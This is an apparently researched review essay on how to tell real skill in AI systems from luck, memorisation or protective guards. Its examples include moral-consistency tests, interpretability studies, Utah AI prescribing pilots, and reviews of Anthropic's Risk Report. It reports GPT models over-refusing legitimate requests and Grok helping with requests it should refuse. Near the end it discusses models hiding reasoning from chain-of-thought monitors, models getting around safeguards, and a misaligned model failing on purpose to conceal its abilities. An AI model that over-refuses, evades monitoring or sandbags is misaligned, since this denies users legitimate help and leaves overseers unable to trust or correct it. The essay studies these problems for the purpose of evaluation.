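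Tests in which models have to act give a less favourable picture. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in charge of three simulated decisions. In one, a support agent decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. The researchers wrote five wordings of each scenario at five levels of seriousness and ran each combination 100 times. They avoided the need for an answer key by setting four conditions that any coherent policy should meet:

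1. The decision stays the same when only the wording changes.
2. As the stakes rise, decisions shift in one direction or not at all.
3. Repeated runs don't split evenly, like coin tosses.
4. The agent takes an option that everyone involved prefers and the authorities permit.

No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to the stakes, recommending the plan in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial and in 2% when it was half the customer's monthly pension. But at one level of one scenario, rewording alone changed how often the model took an action by 99 percentage points, so it must have taken the action almost every time with one wording and almost never with another. An examiner who repeated only one of these wordings would have called the model highly consistent.

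A system can meet the four conditions without weighing any considerations. In another scenario, an agent must decide whether to stop a chemical leak before its manager approves. A system that never acted without approval would get a perfect score, even when the leak threatened a school. Several models scored almost perfectly by doing what an engineer asked, however serious the leak. Libert and colleagues therefore treat their conditions as a minimum, and warn that training models to meet them might encourage rigid rule-following.

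Lazar's group designed another test to detect rigid behaviour. They asked models to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and included control cases in which refusing was right. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case, so they would have looked morally careful if the test had contained only the control cases. Grok distinguished the cases about as poorly, but it erred by helping with many requests it should have refused. Claude and Gemini distinguished them better.

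### Whether people meet the standard

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually make moral judgments by quick intuition and find reasons for them afterwards. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. A student in Moore and Gottlieb's class asked whether humans could pass the tests that Haas and colleagues want for models.

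This is a good reason to give people the same altered cases, which Libert and colleagues didn't do, but not to abandon the idea of competence. Someone who can't explain what is wrong with deceiving the husband may still object when, and only when, deceit is present, and the tests are meant to detect that sensitivity. Lazar adds that laws, institutions and other people's reactions keep human inconsistency in check, and that models may not have equivalent checks.

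Another objection is that users may need only a system that always acts well, whatever its reasons. This would be hard to dispute if users could know that it always would, but in practice they have only a limited record of its behavior. Moral mistakes are also harder to notice than arithmetic mistakes, because people may keep approving of bad advice that sounds wise, while a wrong total eventually fails to match the bank statement.

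A system's reasons also help people predict what it will do in a new kind of decision. Snoswell and colleagues argue that a justification is useful only if the system would apply the same considerations in similar cases. Almost half of the evaluations they surveyed asked models to justify their verdicts, but none checked whether the verdicts depended on the justifications.

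## Evidence from inside the model and from its explanations

To check whether a verdict depends on its accompanying justification, an examiner has to find out what produced the verdict. This is possible in principle with language models, because anyone with a copy of a model can read and change every number inside it. Outside examiners rarely have copies of commercial models, so the internal studies below either come from a developer or use models that anyone can download or small models that the researchers trained themselves.

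### Reading a model and changing it

Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are". The right verb depends on "keys", not on the nearer noun "cabinet". As the model processes the sentence, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can fit a simple formula, called a probe, that predicts from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe is right on new sentences, the activations contain that information.

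Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that this is only a correlation, since the model may not use the information to choose the verb. Similarly, if the table machine had a lamp that lit up whenever the first factor was even, an observer could learn this from the lamp, but removing the lamp wouldn't change the machine's answers.

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which Lasri and colleagues erased the singular-or-plural information from a model's activations. The model then got worse at choosing the correct verb form.

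A drop in performance is still fairly weak evidence, because careless damage to almost any machine makes it work worse. A change is more convincing evidence if it leads to a particular wrong answer that we would expect from the supposed process but not from others. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran tests of this kind at Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. The model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have gone from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers suppressed the activity that stood for Texas and put in activity that stood for California, which they had found by asking the model about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would give no reason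 to expect.

They concluded that the model took both steps and, in parallel, used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. So even a single answer can be both worked out and memorised.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A single artificial neuron usually has many unrelated functions, which makes it hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers therefore built a stand-in for part of the model, using a method they describe in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The stand-in consists of 30 million "features", many of which each respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers trace how the features affect one another, diagram the process they think the model uses, and test it by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

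For addition, they recorded when each feature was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature might respond whenever the second number ends in 9, and another whenever the total is close to 92. When Claude added 36 and 59, they found two main pathways running at the same time:

- **A rough pathway.** Features for "add something near 57" led to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which led to "the sum is near 92".
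- **An exact pathway for the last digit.** A feature for "ends in 9" led to one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which led to "the sum ends in 5".

Together these determine the answer, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. The rough estimate can be off by as much as 4 without changing the result, but if it were off by 6, the model would answer 85 or 105. A person who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so an examiner who saw only that mistake couldn't tell which process had produced it.

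The clearest intervention used a task that involves addition without looking like arithmetic: predicting the year in an academic citation from the journal's volume number. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, so to predict the year, the model in effect has to add 36 to 1959. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active when it did so. The researchers replaced that feature with the one for "9 plus 9", which should change the last digit from 5 to 8, and the model predicted 1998.

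Lindsey and colleagues' technique holds some activations fixed, so certain effects on other features are bound to match the diagram and don't help confirm it. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as the change from 1995 to 1998.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. Its reply described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when they traced the features behind the answer in this conversation, they found the same rough and exact pathways as before. They attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever adjustments made its predictions more accurate, and nothing in training required the two to match.

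### Whether this process is a skill

Part of the process is a lookup table, as is part of Levesque's Book B. The relevant question, as with Book B, is whether the model reuses the stored sums to reach totals it hasn't stored. The "6 plus 9" feature was active in ordinary sums, in citations and in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes that began at minute 6 had to end at minute 45. In the calculation (4 + 5) × 3, the model used features for 4 + 5 to produce an intermediate result, then answered 27.

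Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, borrows a standard for *tacit knowledge* from the philosopher Martin Davies. A network has tacit knowledge of a rule only if the rule describes a structure inside it that causes its answers, even though nobody wrote the rule there. Davies also requires, roughly, that the same structure be at work in all the cases the rule covers. Behaviour that fits the rule is therefore not enough. For example, one network may tell cats from dogs by their ears and another by their pupils. If the two agree on every photograph, the behaviour of each fits both rules, even though each network uses only one.

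By this standard, Claude has tacit knowledge of how last digits add up. The evidence for the rough pathway is weaker, and the diagram doesn't show how the model would add two ten-digit numbers. It is reasonable to conclude that the model has a real skill at adding small numbers in many settings, using an unusual method. It can have this skill even though it describes the method incorrectly, just as someone can ride a bicycle well while misunderstanding the physics.

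The intervention also provides evidence of aptness that no number of correct answers could. A success is apt in Sosa's sense only if it comes from the ability, and when the researchers changed one part of the ability, the answer changed to match. The result also rules out a perfect guard, because a demon correcting the model's output would have kept the prediction at 1995 whatever the researchers did to the features. The reverse inference is less secure, because if an internal change makes no difference to an answer, the cause may be a guard or a second pathway inside the model that reaches the same answer.

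### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

Newton's law can also be used to work out things that Kepler's ellipses can't, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had learned to predict orbits would make the same advance from Kepler to Newton.

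They simulated 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets, and trained a 109-million-parameter model to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect on solar systems it hadn't seen, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average).

Instead of looking for Newton's law among the activations, they gave the model a little further training on new tasks and studied how it generalised. A physicist who knows the law needs few examples, because the law fills in the rest. The tests were as follows:

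1. They made 100 small datasets in which the right output was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities that determine the motion in Newton's theory. After training on each, the model often gave different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state and similar outputs for orbits in very different states.
2. They showed the model the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system and asked for the rest. Its predictions were poor. A very simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same examples, so the examples were sufficient.
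3. They trained the model to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. For five different samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't even mention the distance.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model relied on separate rules of thumb for particular tasks, not on one law. They found something similar in models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. When these models were trained to draw the board, they often made mistakes, but the mistaken board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The models had tracked as much of the board as they needed to predict a legal move.

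This is strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a grasp of the underlying law, but weaker evidence that the model lacked skill at the task it was trained for. Kepler was good at predicting orbits, even though he couldn't have calculated the forces either.

### Which process is the right one

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own arbitrary code, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and a model that can't measure distances accurately has little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

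Liu and colleagues trained new models on plain coordinates, with some random noise added to make them more robust. They also varied how many past positions a model could see. Under Newton's laws, two are enough for a good approximation over a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

They then used probes to look for the force and for the measurements of the ellipse:

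| | Model that sees 2 positions | Model that sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| R² for the ellipse | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| Predictions far ahead | Less accurate | More accurate |

They call the first model Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian model predicted better because it fit a curve through many points, which averages out the noise, while the Newtonian model calculated from only two points, so their noise carried over into its predictions.

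This complicates the idea that an examiner should look for one right process. If the task is to predict undisturbed orbits from noisy observations, fitting an ellipse is a good skill and gives better results than calculating forces. If a second star might pass by, or a spacecraft might fire its engine, the path is no longer the same ellipse and only the force calculation would still work. Liu and colleagues may be right that true scientific understanding requires the law, but whether a system is skilled still depends on the range of cases we have in mind.

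Their evidence has the weakness that Millière and Buckner describe, because probes show only what information is present. In the table, for example, the probe recovered the force fairly well, with an R² of about 0.9, even from the model that supposedly doesn't work with forces. To confirm the two labels, someone would have to alter the force inside the first model and check whether the planet swerves as Newton's laws predict.

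### Right actions with wrong explanations

Claude incorrectly explained how it did addition. A model can also be wrong about the thing it is working on and still act successfully. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, published in March 2026, measured how often this happens, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5.

In one experiment, the model tried to make ten short programs run faster. In each round, it saw a few measurements from the processor, such as how often the program failed to find data in the cache, a small, fast memory. It then named the likely cause of the delay, chose one of 12 changes and saw the result. The change sped up the program 72% of the time, but the model's explanation matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In a second experiment, the model adjusted the training of a small image classifier, for which the measurements are much more informative. There,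 90% of its explanations matched the measurements and 60% of its adjustments succeeded.

In the main example, the model proposed processing several numbers at once (vectorisation) to reduce cache misses in a program called jacobi-2d. The program got faster, but the cache miss rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%, so the improvement must have had another cause. The paper classes this as luck and compares it to the cases in which philosophers deny that a true belief is knowledge.

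There are several reasons to doubt that description. The best speed-up for jacobi-2d was 1.27%, so small that we would need to know how much the running time varies between runs of the same program. Random variation would make a change with no effect look like an improvement about half the time. The paper also reports no success rate for changes picked at random, which we would need for comparison. If random changes succeeded 70% of the time, the model's 72% would show almost no skill, whereas if they succeeded 20% of the time, luck would be unlikely to explain the model's rate.

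The paper's other figures don't settle this. The average success rate was 33% with five earlier rounds visible to the model and 20% with ten, both far below the headline figure. Success at this task evidently depends a lot on the set-up.

The luck claim also conflicts with the paper's own explanation of why the actions worked, which is that they came from rules of thumb the model learned from decades of writing about program optimisation. Success that comes from good rules of thumb isn't luck, even if the model's explanation of why they work is wrong.

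To judge whether a success was skilled, an examiner needs to know whether the action depended on the explanation. If the model chose vectorisation because it wrongly expected fewer cache misses, its success was partly luck, since it reached a good choice through a false belief. If it chose vectorisation because that usually helps with such programs, and the explanation about caches played no part in the choice, the success may have been skilled. An examiner could test this by replacing the stated cause with a different one before the model chooses its action. If the model still chose vectorisation, the original explanation didn't lead to the choice.

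One result in the paper is weak evidence for the second possibility. With longer reasoning, the share of cases in which a successful action came with a wrong explanation fell from 50% to 20%, but the programs didn't run any faster. The explanations seem to have improved without making the actions better. The evidence is weak because the longer reasoning also made the model more cautious about trying uncertain changes.

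The 41% figure is rough because an explanation counts as right if the measurement it mentions moved in the predicted direction. A wrong explanation can pass this test by coincidence, and a right one can fail it if the effect is too small to register. The paper puts the uncertainty at 10 to 15 percentage points. Even so, the gap between actions and explanations is clear enough to show that a convincing explanation is poor evidence of how a system succeeded.

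### Three grades of understanding

In 2026 the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz proposed a way to organise findings like these. They argue that language models do more than count which words occur together, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by the internal structure each one needs.

*Conceptual understanding* requires a feature that connects the many ways one thing can appear. Lindsey and colleagues provide good evidence of such features in Claude. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found largely the same features active in all three. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. But to get this result, they had to activate the new features at six times their normal strength, which put the model in a state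 it would never reach by itself.

*Factual understanding* requires connections between such features, like the one from Dallas to Texas. Budding describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues changed the Eiffel Tower's location in a model's internal record from Paris to Berlin. When the model then described a walk to the tower, it mentioned the Brandenburg Gate. It had connected the edited fact to other things it had learned about Berlin, which would have been impossible if the fact were just a single stored sentence.

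*Principled understanding* requires a compact mechanism that replaces a collection of separate facts. The best-known example is a tiny network that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. It learned a form of addition in which numbers start again from zero after 112, as the hours on a clock do after 12. At first it memorised its training examples and failed on other sums. With further training it learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle, and could then solve sums it had never seen. In the terms used for the multiplication machines, it had replaced a table with a procedure. Finding such a mechanism is also a more direct way to estimate the description length in Choi's measure than testing is.

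The three grades are useful because each needs its own evidence. A model may have a good concept of a planet and many correct facts about orbits but lack the principle, which is all the orbit study tested for. Claude's addition falls between the second and third grades. Its last-digit pathway is a compact rule, but its rough pathway looks more like a set of overlapping approximations.

Beckmann and Queloz also stress that models often run several mechanisms in parallel, as Claude did with Dallas and with 36 + 59. A person who knows a reliable procedure usually relies on it, whereas a model may combine it with shortcuts and memorised answers. This makes aptness a matter of degree. If a procedure and a memorised answer both favour "Austin", an examiner can ask how much each contributes and which would determine the output if they gave different answers, but may find no single process that produced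 "Austin".

### How much the methods cover

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their diagrams for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even in those cases the diagrams capture only a small part of what the model does. Their method doesn't explain the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. One of the important steps in the multilingual study happened in those patterns.

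An examiner who finds no skilled process therefore can't conclude that there isn't one. In about half of the rhyming couplets Claude wrote, the team found that it had picked a rhyme before it began the second line. In the other half, Claude may have improvised, or it may have picked a word for which the stand-in had no feature.

The reasoning that models write out before they answer is much easier to examine. It is also better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the text becomes part of the model's input and can affect the answer. An examiner can test whether it does by altering a step, such as by changing 282 to 292 in the middle of a multiplication. If the final answer goes up by 10, the model was using that step.

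Models' written reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to early training, when a model learns to predict text. The better a model is at prediction, the more it can work out without writing anything down. Later stages of training can also give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains.

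If a model can multiply 47 by 36 without writing anything, it may ignore the altered step and answer 1,692. The examiner then knows that the answer didn't depend on the written step, but not whether it came from a procedure, a memorised product or a mixture of both.

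## Deployed systems protected by checkers, filters or limited options

Companies rarely release a model on its own. They add software that checks its answers, people who review them, or rules that restrict what it may do. A deployed system's good record may therefore be due more to these protections than to the model.

### Accuracy when a system may decline to answer

The simplest protection is to let a system reply "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, call a system accurate if, on every question, it either answers correctly or abstains. This standard is strict, since one wrong answer violates it, but a system that always abstains meets it. Anyone who reports accuracy in this sense therefore also needs to report coverage, the share of questions that the system answers.

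Panigrahy and Sharan prove that perfect accuracy has a cost in coverage. Their theorem is about systems that are accurate and that some group of people assume to be accurate. Every such system must abstain on some problem that those people can solve. In their first example, the task is to judge whether a computer program always stops, whatever its input. Call the system A. The proof constructs a program G, whose input is another program P together with a record of A examining P:

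1. G checks whether the record is genuine and ends with A declaring that P always stops. If not, G stops.
2. If so, G runs P on the input that G itself received, and returns something different from P's result.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly declared that P stops. But A can never declare this about G. If it did, someone could give G a copy of itself and the record of that declaration, and G would have to return something different from its own result, which is impossible. A would also be wrong to declare that G sometimes fails to stop, so it has to abstain. Yet anyone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude from this argument that G always stops.

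The theorem has little bearing on ordinary coverage because it establishes only that each system has at least one such blind spot. A system could abstain on G and still answer every question that people are likely to ask. The people's proof also relies on the assumption that A never errs, which no record of past answers can establish.

### A proposer and a checker

Many products use a proposer to produce answers and a checker to block those it judges wrong. Suppose a perfect checker blocks every wrong answer and no right ones. One company pairs it with a strong proposer that is wrong 20% of the time, and another pairs it with a weak proposer that is wrong 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, the first system releases 800 right answers and the second releases 100. Neither releases a wrong answer, so only the share of answers blocked, 20% or 90%, distinguishes the two systems.

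Now suppose that the checker catches 99% of errors and still lets every right answer through:

| | Strong proposer | Weak proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before checking | 200 | 900 |
| Answers blocked | 198 | 891 |
| Answers released | 802 | 109 |
| Errors among released answers | 2 (0.25%) | 9 (8.3%) |

With the same checker, the weak system's error rate is 33 times as high, so an examiner who knows how good the checker is can learn something about the proposer from the released answers. An examiner who doesn't know this can't tell whether an error rate of 0.25% comes from the strong proposer with this checker or from the weak one with a checker that catches 99.97% of errors.

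Some systems try again whenever the checker blocks an answer, which makes the proposers even harder to tell apart. If each try has the same independent chance of success, the strong proposer needs 1.25 tries on average to get an answer past the perfect checker, and the weak one needs 10. With a limit of 50 tries per question, the weak proposer fails on only about 0.5% of questions. Users see two systems that answer almost everything and never make a mistake, and the difference shows up only in the company's logs and computing bill.

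### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics comes closest to having a perfect checker. Lean, a proof-checking program, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind, but they don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version of the proof followed a day later, and the company published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Lean makes the result certain, but it doesn't explain the discovery, because the models found the proof before the Lean version existed.

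Even a checker that takes part in the search can do most of the narrowing down only if right answers are common among the candidates. On a question with four options, a random guesser with a perfect checker finds the answer within four tries. But there are about 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 10,000 characters drawn from 50 symbols. Even if billions of them were valid proofs, a random guesser would almost certainly never find one, so the proposer has to do nearly all the narrowing down.

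Stored answers can't explain the whole proof either, because the problem was open and had no known proof. The result is therefore strong evidence of mathematical skill somewhere in the system that produced it. How much of that skill belongs to a single model depends on how many attempts failed, which tools the models used and how much people helped.

### Assuring the guard instead of the model

Few fields have a checker as good as Lean. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain what engineers can do when they can't vouch for the main part of a system. They use "assurance" to mean a justified claim that harmful failures will stay below some rate, typically one in a billion demands for the most critical systems. Under the 3/n rule, engineers would need 3 billion failure-free trials to support that rate by testing alone, so they also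 rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works.

Bloomfield and Rushby think such an understanding is infeasible for machine learning, because a learned system's behaviour comes from training on examples and its inner workings are opaque. The studies of Claude's internal features are too incomplete to change this. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want engineers to assume that the learned part will sometimes fail, and to surround it with simpler parts they can understand and verify.

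A guard can be much simpler than the system it protects. Driving through traffic is difficult, but a guard that stops a car from hitting a stationary obstacle mainly needs to know the braking distance,

v²/(2a),

where v is the car's speed and a is the rate at which it can slow down. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the distance is 40 metres. If the obstacle is nearly that close and the car hasn't started to brake, the guard applies the brakes.

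Bloomfield and Rushby argue that good guards can give engineers strong assurance about a whole system while assuming very little about its AI. Suppose the learned part makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 demands and the guard fails once in 10,000. If these failures are independent, they coincide once in a million demands. About 300 trials without a dangerous mistake would support the figure for the learned part, and engineers could support the guard's figure by analysing and testing it. But if fog blinds both parts, every failure of the guard may coincide with a mistake by the learned part, and the combined rate could be as high as one in 10,000.

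Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this strategy requires well-defined safety requirements, so that the guard can recognise an error. Bad moral advice has no equivalent of the braking formula. They also acknowledge that many guards need AI to perceive their surroundings. The car's guard can calculate a distance of 40 metres, but it also needs the obstacle's location. Their remedies include several different methods of perception, narrow operating conditions, and simpler guards around those that use AI, until the last layer is conventional engineering.

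In its pure form, this approach does not rely on the learned part being trustworthy, so a successful safety argument is no evidence that the part is skilled. It is also no evidence that the system is useful. A car that brakes at every shadow is operationally very safe but gets nowhere, and a system that always abstains is similarly safe but useless.

### Judging the protected system as a whole

Examiners may sometimes need to assess the whole system, including its guard, rather than the model alone. Passengers in a self-driving car, for example, depend on the whole car and not just its planning software. We also credit mathematicians with their theorems even when referees found mistakes in their drafts. A model that notices its own mistake while reasoning is using a skill, and it seems arbitrary to withhold credit just because a separate program notices the mistake instead.

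Bloomfield and Rushby add a practical reason for judging the whole. Complex systems often fail because parts that each meet their specifications interact in unexpected ways. They cite the Ariane 5 explosion as one such failure and say that many others result from drawing the system boundary too narrowly. For example, Jatho and colleagues studied a prescription drug monitoring system and a face recognition system used in criminal justice, including the people and institutions around them. They found previously unrecognised hazards in both cases.

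These are convincing reasons to judge the whole system when deciding whether to use it as it is. But companies replace models, remove reviewers to save money and sell the same model for other purposes. The old record then applies to an arrangement that no longer exists, as a perfect record for Sam's calculator would if the demon left. This also answers the complaint about arbitrariness, because a mathematician who is good at finding her own mistakes still has that ability when she works on the next problem, whereas a model moved to another product no longer has its external checker.

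### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In a pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, an app from the company Nolla Health scans a patient's face from five angles, asks about medical history and can issue a first prescription for acne without a doctor's appointment. Strict limits reduce the harm it could do. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app treats only mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that it leaves any drug that isn't topical to the company's clinicians. The app therefore could not prescribe isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, even if it chose treatments at random.

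Physicians' involvement decreases in three stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
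| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a monthly sample of 10%, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state and must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

Physicians can stop a bad prescription in the first stage, but from the second stage on they discover it only after the patient has it. The first 100 patients' outcomes are therefore a poor guide to later patients' outcomes, because the early prescriptions reflect the physicians' judgment as well as the AI's. The agreement rate is a better guide because it is based on what the AI proposed before physicians intervened. At 95% agreement, physicians would object to about 20 prescriptions among 400 patients in the second stage, and the app would already have issued all 20.

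The state's measure is sensible, but 100 patients is a small sample. A system whose true agreement rate was only 90% would still score 95 or more out of 100 about 6% of the time. If none of the 100 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3%, by the 3/n rule.

A high agreement rate is also weak evidence of skill. Several creams may be acceptable for the same patient, and a physician may approve one without considering it the best choice. If one common cream suited 95% of the patients who qualify, an app that prescribed it to everyone would be expected to reach the target without using the photographs. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Comparing the app's choices on those cases with a fixed prescription could show whether the app is skilled at choosing treatments.

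Utah's earlier pilot raises a similar problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* covers an AI that renews existing prescriptions but can't start new ones, change a treatment plan or prescribe controlled substances. The developer, Doctronic, says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). A figure like that would mean little for renewals, because a doctor has already chosen the drug. If 99% of requests deserve renewal, a program that approved everything would agree with doctors 99% of the time and miss every patient who should stop taking the drug.

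Doctronic also supplies more useful evidence, which shows what its supervising clinicians had to correct and how much it mattered. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it gives the state case-by-case comparisons of the system's outputs with the clinicians' decisions, graded by risk. The reported incidents ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk.

Fadul would like to extend Nolla's system to patients aged 13 and over, and sees promise in radiology, urinary tract infections and influenza. If the system's good results come mainly from easy cases and a short list of mild treatments, agreement should fall and mistakes should become more serious as the list grows. If they come from skill at assessing skin, they might carry over to other skin conditions, but neither explanation gives a reason to expect success with influenza.

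The company can't make such a change by itself. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), it may offer only the services in its proposal, and all parties must agree in writing to any amendment. The contract also bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's outputs, so on that point the state treats the company as responsible for the whole product.

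### Low risk because of limited ability

A model's limited abilities can protect people much as a short list of treatments can. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. It separately claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

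The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

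They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions.

Some invented figures show why the reason for a low risk matters. For a catastrophe of this kind to occur, a model has to attempt something harmful, be able to carry it out and get past the safeguards. Suppose examiners can show only that the chance of an attempt is below 10% and that safeguards would fail less than half the time. If they can also show that an attempt would succeed less than once in 100,000 times without safeguards, the overall risk is below

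0.1 × 0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.0000005,

or one in 2 million. Now suppose that a later model could succeed half the time. With the same evidence about its aims and safeguards, the examiners could claim only that the risk is below 2.5%, which is 50,000 times as high.

If limited ability keeps the risk low, the risk should rise as models improve. If safeguards keep it low, it should stay low until a model learns to get around them. Good aims might keep it low for longer, provided that training gives stronger models the same aims. By METR's assessment, the July models' good record is due mostly to limited ability, so it is weak evidence about their successors.

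There are already signs that the models are becoming less limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic provided extensive non-public data, also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Each stronger model therefore needs a new assessment of what it can do.

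### Measuring the parts separately

An examiner with access to the parts of a protected system can find out what each contributes by taking three measurements:

1. Score the model's answers before the guard acts.
2. Swap in a weak model, leave the guard in place and score the system again.
3. Count how often the guard intervenes, and how often it is right to do so.

Suppose an examiner applied this design to an acne app with 1,000 stored cases, so that no patient would be at risk. Dermatologists who haven't seen the app's choices decide which treatments are acceptable in each case. Reviewers then replace 90% of the unacceptable choices with acceptable ones and leave the rest alone. The results might be:

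| What chooses the treatment | Acceptable before review | Replaced by reviewers | Acceptable after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app | 960 | 36 | 996 |
| The same cream for everyone | 930 | 63 | 993 |
| A random choice from the list | 600 | 360 | 960 |

After review, the app is only 0.3 percentage points better than the fixed cream. Before review, the app makes 40 bad choices, compared with 70 for the fixed cream, so it has some skill at matching treatments to patients. But it succeeds mostly because one cream suits nearly everyone. The reviewers also make a large difference, since random choice with their help performs as well as the app alone.

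Intervention counts can mislead without the other two measurements. A reviewer who approves everything never intervenes, which makes any model look perfect. But if the 99% checker also blocked half of the right answers, it would block about 60% of the strong proposer's output and make that proposer look weak. To measure a guard directly, the examiner can plant answers known to be wrong. A guard that catches all of 300 planted errors probably misses fewer than 1% of errors of that kind.

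Removing a guard can also disturb the model. Some guards return an error message with hints for the next attempt, so the examiner should score the first attempt separately from later ones. If the software crashes without a reply from the guard, removing the guard has broken the system, and the test doesn't measure the model's skill.

When the concern is catastrophic harm, putting a stronger or deliberately misaligned model behind the same safeguards, in a simulation where it can do no damage, would be more informative than swapping in a weak model, which would be harmless behind any safeguard. If the safeguards stop the substitute, they explain part of the system's record. If they don't, that record must be due more to the original model's limits or good behaviour.

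To find out whether a model does no harm in use only because it lacks the ability, examiners can ask the original model to carry out a harmful task in a simulation, with no safeguards. Success would show that it has the ability and that something else has kept it from doing harm. Failure is harder to interpret, because a misaligned model might fail on purpose to hide what it can do.
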